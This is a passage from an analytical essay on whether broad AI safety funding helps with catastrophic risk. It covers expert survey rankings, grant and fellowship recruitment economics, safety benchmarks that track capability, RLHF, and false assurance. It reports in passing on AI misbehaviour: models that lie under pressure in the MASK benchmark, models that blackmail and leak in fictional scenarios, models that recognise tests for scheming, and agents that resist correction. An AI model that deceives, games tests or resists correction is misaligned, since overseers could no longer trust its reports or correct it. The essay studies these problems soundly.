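Two other methods with roots in privacy have a better chance of helping. *Unlearning*, which researchers first developed to remove a person's data from a trained model, might also remove dangerous knowledge. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to hide data even from the people who run the computer. A developer can use it to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, from thieves who could otherwise run the model without its safeguards.

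### What researchers thought was worth funding

In 2025 a group led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked specialists which research directions deserved money (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). The group listed 105 directions, and respondents rated those they knew about from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. *Importance* was how strongly they agreed that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* was how strongly they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each direction's score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

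Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came next (20.22), followed by tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Three of the top 15 look like mainstream topics: managing conflicts between values, validating interpretability methods, and improving evaluation methods in general. The count rises to six if it includes the three entries on systems of several agents, an old subject in computer science.

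The mainstream methods mostly did worse. Among the 76 directions with enough ratings to rank, uncertainty estimation came 35th, explainability 40th, defence against jailbreaks 51st, formal verification 54th and robustness to small alterations 65th. Unlearning, which O'Brien and colleagues grouped with other ways of making targeted changes to a model, came 67th, and control theory, the background of many NSF grantees, came 72nd. Confidential computing was an exception at 23rd, and its importance rating of 4.57 was slightly higher than that of tests of hacking ability.

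These scores don't clearly favor frontier-risk research. Debate, the method that the oversight team might study, came 32nd with a score of 14.35, barely above uncertainty estimation at 14.06. Dividing one score by another doesn't give a transfer rate, because the scores measure how strongly people agree with two statements. The threshold for importance is also far below a catastrophe. A software fault in a large fleet of self-driving cars could kill 100 people without threatening human control of anything.

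The sample is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, mostly people whose papers they had used as examples of each direction, and 53 took part. The list of directions drew heavily on a review of safety problems in large language models. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most worked in machine learning or computer science. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how many people were rating their own specialities. Eight of the top 15 directions had importance ratings from only three or four people each. The top-ranked direction was one of them, with a perfect 5 from three people.

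The ranking omits all 11 directions in fairness and privacy because too few people rated them. For the same reason, it omits all four directions on systems other than language models, including robots and self-driving vehicles, an area that received much of NSF's money. These omissions suggest that few respondents work on these subjects, and they don't mean the directions scored low. A survey of hospital engineers would presumably have produced a different list.

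The table ranks the methods by what they have demonstrably done for frontier models, with more credit for results that held up under attack. Formal verification ranks below uncertainty estimation because its proofs cover the software around a model, not the model itself. It may well have better prospects, though, because it is the only method here whose results don't depend on the AI's cooperation.

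| Rank | Method | Demonstrated use with frontier AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial robustness | Repeated attack and redesign produced classifiers with fewer vulnerabilities and fewer needless refusals | Covers misuse in chosen subjects; experts still broke one version |
| 2 | Interpretability | Probes made those classifiers much cheaper; newer methods revealed unspoken awareness of tests | Not reliable enough to be the main defence; frontier-risk researchers developed the newer methods |
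| 3 | Uncertainty estimation and detection of unfamiliar inputs | Caught some made-up answers from older language models | Misses consistent falsehoods, including deliberate ones |
| 4 | Formal verification | AI systems help to prove that software is correct | Needs a precise specification, which nobody has for a chatbot |
| 5 | Privacy methods | Plausible uses in protecting model weights and removing dangerous knowledge, but little evidence of results | Standard guarantees concern individual records |
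| 6 | Fairness methods | None found for catastrophic risk | Compare common outcomes between groups chosen in advance |

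## Does broad funding bring researchers to catastrophic-risk work?

A grant for fracture detectors that did nothing for frontier models could still be a good use of frontier-risk money if it brought in people who later worked on those models. Supporters of broad funding expect a call for proposals on a general subject such as reliability to draw established academics, including some who would ignore a call about extinction. Those academics would use their grants to train doctoral students, some of whom would gradually move on to frontier-risk problems.

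Academics do apply for these grants. The Future of Life Institute's *And the Winners Are* (2015) reports that one of the first grant rounds for AI safety attracted almost 300 proposals, and that 37 teams would share about $7 million. The grants plausibly also train students, since research grants often pay for them. But nobody seems to have measured how many of these students move to frontier-risk work. Measuring that would require a list of the students on each grant, a record of their later jobs, and a similar group of students without such grants for comparison.

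The number of additional researchers that a grant produces is

*n* × *m* × *c*,

where *n* is the number of students it trains, *m* is the share who move to frontier-risk work, and *c* is the share of those who would not have moved without the grant. Suppose a $1 million project trains two students, one student in ten moves, and half of those who move would have done so anyway. The project then produces 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 additional researchers, at a cost of $10 million each. If half of the students move, the cost falls to $2 million. These inputs are only illustrative, and no published figure for *m* would help a funder choose between them.

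### What a count of papers can show

One argument for a broad funding call is that talk of extinction puts researchers off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons. They think it may also mislead the public about what the field does and lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

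To show how broad the field already is, they reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. This produced 2,666 papers, and tracing related work from 11 influential papers added another 117. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain, as the fracture detector probably does.

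The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, followed by papers on monitoring, which included explainability and privacy. The smallest group, on "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that resist correction and a few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put other work on misaligned goals in a separate group, so the smallest group doesn't include all frontier-risk research.

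Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review supports their claim that published safety research covers much more than extinction, although a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers. The review is also old for this field, since they finished their search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much frontier-risk research first appears.

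A count of papers can't show whether anyone was recruited to catastrophic-risk work. The same number of robustness papers could come from researchers who later move to misalignment or from researchers who never do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't track whether authors changed subjects, and they didn't ask researchers whether talk of extinction had kept them away. Their argument about exclusion may be right, but it needs evidence other than a paper count.

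More recent counts show that many researchers have taken up frontier safety. An automated classification of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, which put fairness and general reliability in separate categories, found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. Even if the search missed some links, most of the growth came from people without frontier-risk money. Language models had become central to their field, and companies wanted to make them safer. This is encouraging, but it makes it harder to argue that broad grants are needed to recruit researchers.

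Fairness research looks like a less promising source of recruits. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide.

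More encouragingly, 51% of authors in their data with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Some may have moved from one field to the other, while others may just have used a few terms from both. The papers' dates could show who moved and when, but Roytburg and Miller didn't test this.

### Paying scientists to change direction

Economists have tracked scientists in other fields to see whether money changes what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used data on NIH competitions that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic, then looked at who applied. Scientists show how much they dislike changing direction when they pass up money for an unfamiliar topic but compete for similar sums close to their own work.

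Scientists strongly dislike changing research direction. Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) estimates that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30%, which is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Similarity to earlier work also affected applications far more than budget size did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

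Myers also compared winners with losers who had equally good proposals but worse luck with the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. However, Myers found that these competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted funding.

Computer scientists can probably change direction more cheaply than biologists, who may need new equipment and animals. But if computer scientists also prefer topics close to their own, a broad call will be popular largely because few applicants have to change topics. NSF's average first-round award in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about $1 million. By Myers's estimate, that would be far too little to get an established biomedical scientist to move very far from their current topic.

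Narrower calls for proposals seem to be better at drawing researchers to a topic. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won US energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. The winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general NSF calls. The NSF safety programme was somewhere between the two in breadth, because it had a definite theme but allowed research on almost any kind of machine.

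Even if funding draws researchers to a new topic, they may not stay. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with grants on themes chosen by the funder changed their research more than those who had proposed their own topics, but both groups tended to move back toward their earlier work when the grants ended.

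In Sweden, winning a grant may not have affected how far researchers moved towards the funded topic. Mancuso reports in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* that people who applied to targeted calls moved towards the topic more than similar people who didn't apply, but that rejected applicants moved about as far as successful ones. Writing a proposal may be enough to interest someone in a subject, in which case a funder could recruit people just by publishing a good call, or the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Myers, however, did find a difference between successful and rejected applicants.

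For AI safety itself, the most useful follow-up is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which assessed the 37 projects from the 2015 round after a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000 to the round. Its staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.

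The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they hadn't examined the projects in depth. By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but the update doesn't report how many researchers intended to stay in the field. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Sums like these are unlikely to have redirected many professors.

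### Relabelling

After the 2015 round, Open Philanthropy became more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. A group that designs drone controllers, for example, might relabel them "safe AI" and change nothing else. Myers's results suggest that this is tempting because redescribing research is far easier than changing its direction.

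Researchers who relabel their work are not necessarily being dishonest. The drone group may sincerely believe that its work has always been about safety, and by the engineering definition it has. The work may also be useful for frontier systems. But if the group would have done it anyway, the funder has recruited nobody and has mostly saved another funder money.

The risk that researchers will relabel existing work as safety research depends on the form of the grant. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post in favour of university research, compared endowing a professorship in AI safety with funding a particular project. He suspected that a university would take the endowment, let its professors carry on as before and "shoehorn" the right words into press releases. A funder can judge a specific project on its merits. But researchers can still relabel an existing project,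 because they can describe it specifically too.

The text comparison that Popp and colleagues used for energy could reveal relabelling in the NSF programme, whose grantees' names and publications are public. A large change in their papers would not prove the grant caused it, since language models have changed all of computer science since 2023. But if the papers on drones continued exactly as before, that would be fairly strong evidence that the grant had recruited nobody. Open Philanthropy helped pay for this programme six years after recording its worry about relabelled work, so it has good reason to want this comparison done.

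### The median researcher

Some people think that successful recruitment could also be harmful. *The Median Researcher Problem* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that roughly average researchers, rather than the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread in a scientific field. If most researchers in a field don't understand statistics, bad statistical work will spread even if the best researchers can see its flaws. A small community with a high average can therefore do better than a large field whose best researchers are just as good.

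Wentworth's argument applies to diffusion, though the post isn't about grant programmes. Suppose 600 people choose projects by how much they would reduce catastrophic risk, and a broad programme adds 700 who choose projects by what a conference will accept. The typical member of the field would then belong to the second group. Newcomers would learn what counts as good work from that group, and reviewers drawn from it would decide what gets published.

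A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, expected most new money to go to making chatbots and cars do what their developers intended, to responsible use and privacy, and to traditional hazard analysis, because students and their advisers need publications. Conference papers partly fit this prediction. Of 2,328 frontier safety papers accepted since 2019, the automated classification put only 34 under scheming and deception and nine under AI control. However, researchers publish much of their work on these subjects outside conferences, and the largest category, interpretability, with 657 papers, is hardly a distraction from catastrophic-risk work.

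Wentworth offers little evidence for the claim and says he believes it mostly from watching how people spread research. His critics offer plausible alternatives. One thinks influence is concentrated in a minority of researchers, so the average researcher matters less. Another recalls a researcher who knew the work in his field had weak foundations but thought this was how the field worked, which suggests a problem of incentives rather than competence. A third points out that average engineers copy the best ones because anybody can see whose machine works.

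The comparison with engineering is useful because failure is easier to see in some areas of AI safety than in others. Attackers will soon break a bad defence against jailbreaks, and the average researcher will notice, but every model may pass a bad test for scheming, and nobody may find out for years that the test is bad. Wentworth's argument is therefore most worrying for research on misaligned systems that hide their intentions, where the field depends more on its members' judgement.

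Supporters of universities reply that academic standards would improve the field. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that peer review gives them tight feedback. It also suggests that the main shortage may be of experienced researchers who can supervise others. Supervision is part of a professor's job, and researchers who work independently may have nobody to point out their errors.

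One commenter agreed that graduate students probably get better mentoring in universities, but said it would mostly be on irrelevant problems. Another noted that companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability. The post's author replied that university researchers invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both are mainstream explainability tools, so they show that universities have talented researchers, but not that those researchers will move to frontier problems.

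The point about mentors seems right to me, but it is a reason to pay good professors to supervise frontier-risk projects.

It gives no reason to pay researchers for the work they already do. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes one approach, in which the safety research organisation used $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers nominated by trusted experts. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, for research on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems.

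### Fellowships and active recruitment

By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical work, up from 100. These counts cover the staff of known organisations, so they probably miss many of the professors and doctoral students whom broad funding is supposed to bring in. The 2026 estimate of 1,400 may miss them too.

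Fellowships have supplied a noticeable part of this workforce. MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, has had 446 fellows in four years. It reports that about 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If that share held for all 446 fellows, about 357 would work in the field, roughly a quarter of a workforce of 1,400.

Many MATS participants would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, so those accepted were already keen and able. When MATS asked early alumni about their publications, 10% said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. This effect is useful but much smaller than the 80% figure might suggest.

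A later survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer it. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Some of the benefit may therefore come from helping people win jobs that someone else would have filled. MATS could get a better estimate of the programme's effect by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's funding cutoff.

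Even on cautious assumptions, fellowships look like a cheap way to recruit researchers. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and staff support. If the full cost is $100,000, 80% of fellows go into the field, and only a quarter of those would not have done so otherwise, each fellowship produces 0.2 additional researchers, or one for every $500,000 spent. A $1 million broad grant that trains two students could match this only if both moved to frontier-risk work and neither would have done so without the grant.

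This comparison slightly undervalues the broad grant because it leaves out the research the grant pays for. At a transfer rate of 0.1, that research is worth $100,000 of frontier-risk work, so recruitment has to justify the other $900,000, which would still take 1.8 additional researchers. A fellowship can't turn a beginner into a senior scientist in 12 weeks, and it needs senior scientists as mentors. A few professors who changed direction could therefore be worth more than the same number of fellows.

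Grantmakers can also approach people directly. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the foundation, including conversations in which a grantmaker tries to interest potential grantees in neglected work. In one case, a researcher asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 of computing, and after several conversations he and a colleague received $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a formal verification company, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

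Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* has a similar story. In August 2023 four of its regrantors, who give away money on Manifund's behalf, put $143,000 into starting the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Both stories come from people promoting something, a job in one case and a fundraising campaign in the other, and neither includes the approaches that failed. Direct recruitment also takes grantmakers' time, which is already scarce.

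A funder can welcome newcomers without funding mainstream topics. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which announced its $40 million call in 2025, invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the subjects on its list. The fracture-detector team could have applied, but only with a proposal on a different topic. Inviting newcomers in this way keeps most of the recruiting benefit that supporters of diffusion want, though it misses an unknown number of people whom any mention of catastrophe would drive away.

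### Doctoral students and short timelines

If a funder needs a year to run a competition and a student needs five more to finish a doctorate, a funding call published in 2026 would produce its first graduates in about 2032. That is too late for a donor who expects decisive advances in AI by 2030, however many of those graduates choose frontier-risk work. One critic of *The role of academia in AI Safety* accepted that universities might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10".

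Most donors are unsure when AI will have advanced too far for new researchers to help, so suppose instead that the chance of this happening is the same each year. The table gives the probability that a recruit is ready in time, assuming the doctoral route takes six years and a fellowship takes six months.

| Annual chance that time runs out | Still time after six years | Still time after six months |
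|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 95% |
| 25% | 18% | 87% |

At 3% a year, the delay hardly matters, and the better training could easily make up for it. At 25%, a new doctoral graduate would have to be nearly five times as useful as a former fellow to have the same expected value.

The calculation underestimates what doctoral students contribute, because they do research before they graduate. Students halfway through a doctorate can also change topic in months, and a professor who changes direction can bring several of them along. A donor with short timelines might therefore still fund university researchers who could start frontier-risk work this year. Fellowships already support some people who can move this quickly. MATS reports that 61% of the scholars who stayed on for its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

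## Can broad funding increase the danger?

A grant does *harm* only if catastrophic risk ends up higher than if nobody had spent the money, which means its transfer rate is below zero. It is a *waste* if the money could have reduced the risk more elsewhere, even if its transfer rate is positive. A grant that recruits nobody and produces nothing useful for frontier models leaves the risk unchanged, so it may be wasteful but isn't harmful.

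The distinction between waste and harm matters most when money can't be moved between budgets. If a health agency pays for the fracture detector out of a medical budget, oversight research loses no funding, so someone who cares only about catastrophe can't object that the money was wasted. That person would still have reason to object if the detector did harm.

Harm could happen in two main ways. Reliability research might make AI systems more capable, or get them into use sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Or people might mistake progress on ordinary reliability for progress on catastrophic risk and take fewer precautions. (Lower research standards in a larger field could make this mistake more likely.)

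### Reliability, capability and deployment

Many methods that make a system more reliable also make it more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika call gains in general capability *capabilities externalities* when they are a side effect of safety research. They think these gains have a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or its goals are wrong.

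Reliability also affects when companies release a product. Suppose an AI agent can run a firm's accounts but deletes an important file about once every hundred tasks. Few firms would buy it. If researchers fix the deletions, the agent goes on sale and gets access to thousands of firms' money. This is good if the deletions and any more serious misbehaviour had the same cause, since the fix deals with both. But if the agent is also misaligned in a way that appears only when it has more power, the fix leaves that misalignment in place and removes a fault that was helping to keep the agent out of use.

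The fracture detector doesn't raise this worry, because no version of it could take control of anything. The same is true of most of the robots and vehicles in the NSF programme. The worry applies mainly to reliability research on general-purpose models, which is also the mainstream research most likely to help with frontier risk. A funder who picks mainstream projects for that reason will therefore also tend to pick the ones with the most potential for harm.

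### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, simply measure general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised score on test *j*, the model's capability score is

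*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ,

with the weights *w*ⱼ chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low.

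The table gives some of their results. Higher scores always mean safer, so a negative number means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering long reading questions used in oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Resisting older kinds of misleading text | 0.66 and 0.82 (two benchmarks) |
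| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI judges prefer | 0.62 and 0.79 (two benchmarks) |
| Avoiding social bias | −0.37 to 0.33 (three benchmarks) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 (three kinds of attack) |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 (three subjects) |

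About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Sometimes the result depended on how researchers calculated the score. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it reflects how often a model is right as well as how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

The strong correlations don't follow the boundary between mainstream and frontier-risk research. Bias, a mainstream subject, had low correlations, while question sets from scalable oversight, a frontier-risk subject, had some of the highest. The oversight result is less damaging than it looks, because researchers use these questions to try out methods of supervision, and a better model will naturally answer more of them. An oversight experiment succeeds if the supervisor judges the answers better with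 a method such as debate than without it. Ren and colleagues reply that much of the work called scalable oversight has in practice turned into improving scores in mathematics and question answering.

Correlations across models also can't show that safety research made any model more capable. Larger models trained with more computing power do better at almost everything, which would produce a high correlation even if no safety researcher had ever worked on them. To find out whether a method increases capability, researchers have to apply it to one model and test that model before and after.

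A high correlation is better evidence of waste than of danger. If the next generation of models will do better on a test anyway, funders have less reason to pay for the improvement now. Ren and colleagues drew much the same lesson, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their work, advises researchers to focus on safety problems "that aren’t solved with scale".

Later studies make the overall pattern look less simple. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other safety tests, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. The scoring method often mattered more than the subject. Benchmarks judged by another language model tended to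 rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that small samples can be badly misleading. Scores on two benchmarks for AI agents seemed negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation disappeared across 18 models (0.02). Ren and colleagues used 26 models, several from the same families, so their moderate correlations deserve some caution too.

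### Favouring safety over capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how much each new method improves both a safety measure and general capability. They want methods that make a system safer than it would have become anyway, and the most cautious researchers would choose methods that hardly affect capability.

For example, suppose that ordinary image classifiers gain two points on a test of spotting unfamiliar images for each extra point of accuracy. A method that adds three points of accuracy and six points on the test only follows this trend, while a method that adds the same six points without raising accuracy improves the balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika present results suggesting that such gains are possible in this area, so at least one mainstream topic meets their standard.

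NSF's 2023 call applied a rough version of the rule by excluding projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. A funder could go further and ask grantees to report both numbers. But the rule is better at screening out harmful projects than at finding helpful ones. A method for fairer lending might pass because it doesn't increase capability, yet do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. The rule could also count against a more accurate fracture detector, although the extra accuracy endangers nobody.

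Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities in order to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second point also partly supports the researchers who object, because a safety researcher who makes an advance does less harm if others would soon have made it.

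Insisting on methods without commercial value also has a drawback. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves want researchers to make safety features cheaper so that developers will include more of them, and developers should be most willing to adopt a method that makes a model both safer and more useful.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known example of such a method came from frontier-risk researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team and its collaborators trained GPT-3 to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

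The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred the trained one 85% of the time. The trained models were also safer in some ordinary respects. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but they showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

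This training later helped make ChatGPT a success, though people disagree about how much. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic replied that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that effect to the training. The critic estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8–16 weeks, while Christiano thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by only 1–4 weeks.

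Christiano and the critic disagreed mainly about what would have happened without this research. Christiano argued that other researchers would have developed the same training or something equally good, and that good example dialogues alone would have produced a similar product. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and which outsiders guessed had been trained without this kind of human feedback. Another commenter thought poor training data could explain the difference.

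Both estimates are guesses, and neither covers whether the method raised or lowered catastrophic risk overall. But the case weakens the argument that diffusion is especially dangerous, because if any safety-minded research has noticeably sped up AI, it was probably this work. A grant for medical classifiers would have been much less likely to do so.

### False assurance

The other possible harm is that people see AI systems making fewer ordinary mistakes and conclude that the systems have become safer in every way. This could happen even if the systems don't become more capable.

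*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) illustrates why this would be an error. It put models under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally to find out what they believed. It counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right (a correlation of 0.87) but were less honest under pressure (−0.60). Wang and colleagues separately compared about 20 models and found that those with more factual knowledge and reasoning ability did better at retail tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

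Some companies have used doubtful measures of safety. For example, Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results from one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure. The text in that part makes the right answer clear, and models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison with the questions that test for bias.

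Desai and colleagues found a related problem in newer releases. A typical question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, but BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

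A high score can even be meaningless. R-Judge is a benchmark on which models read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Its headline score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

2*π*/(1 + *π*).

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of the 21 models they tested.

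These are failures of measurement. There seems to be no documented case of a company relaxing a precaution against catastrophe because of progress on reliability. Among governments, the closest example is probably the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The summit's statement included a promise of further work on information integrity and transparency under the heading "Trust and Safety", but no such promise about loss of control. That looks more like a change of political priorities than a mistake caused by research. Open Philanthropy, a funder, greatly increased its spending on AI risk after its grant to NSF, so it evidently didn't take the grant to mean that the problem was under control.

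The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring, because false assurance is hard to observe. Officials rarely announce that they dropped a safeguard because a benchmark score improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the worry little weight in 2022, partly because many companies then had no safety effort credible enough to mislead anyone. That reason is weaker now that leading companies routinely publish safety results with their models.

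Frontier-risk research can mislead people too, and more directly. A test for scheming could persuade a company to release a dangerous system if the model can recognise the test, whereas a test of fracture detectors is very unlikely to do so. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends, among other things, mapping what a benchmark can and can't measure. Funders could easily require something similar by asking grantees to say which risks their results don't cover.

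### How much harm would outweigh the benefit?

Suppose $10 million of oversight research would reduce the probability of a permanent loss of human control by *b*, and the mainstream project has a transfer rate of *t* before counting side effects. The project is harmful overall if its side effects raise that probability by more than *t* × *b*. If *b* is 1 in 100,000 and *t* is 0.1, the limit is 1 in a million. These illustrative inputs help compare the two kinds of harm.

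Suppose that each week sooner AGI arrives raises the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, or about half a percentage point per year. A $10 million project would then do more harm than good if it brought AGI forward by more than about 100 minutes.

Supporters of academic grants can fairly reply that such sums are tiny compared with industry's spending. NSF's $20 million programme is 0.04% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. In the argument over ChatGPT, Christiano guessed that an extra $10 billion of investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. At that rate, $10 million would bring it forward by 10 to 20 minutes, well below the limit. The critic's estimate of 8–16 weeks would imply 80 to 160 minutes, which could exceed the limit. But the critic's estimate included the race that ChatGPT set off between Google and Microsoft, and a university project is unlikely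 to start a similar race.

However, averages are a poor guide to rare ideas. Training from human feedback had far more influence than its 40 contractors would suggest. A project with a 1 in 200 chance of producing an idea that brings AGI forward by two weeks would also reach the 100-minute limit in expectation. This worry is negligible for fracture detectors and drones, but reasonable for research that makes general-purpose agents more dependable. Funders of that research should ask for Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements.

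Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that would reduce the probability of losing control by 1 in 1,000. The $10 million project would be harmful if the false assurance it created made the government over a tenth of a percentage point more likely to drop the safeguard. A single classifier grant probably wouldn't have that effect, but a large public programme might if ministers presented it as their answer to catastrophic risk, even if all of its research were sound.

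Reliable systems also prevent accidents, which matters to anyone who cares about more than catastrophe. Raising the probability of human extinction by one in a billion amounts to about eight expected deaths among people alive today. A fracture detector that works well in many hospitals could plausibly save more than eight lives. A grant could therefore slightly increase catastrophic risk and still do more good than harm, although a donor who gave the money to prevent extinction would have reason to feel misled.

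## In what sense is a broad portfolio a hedge?

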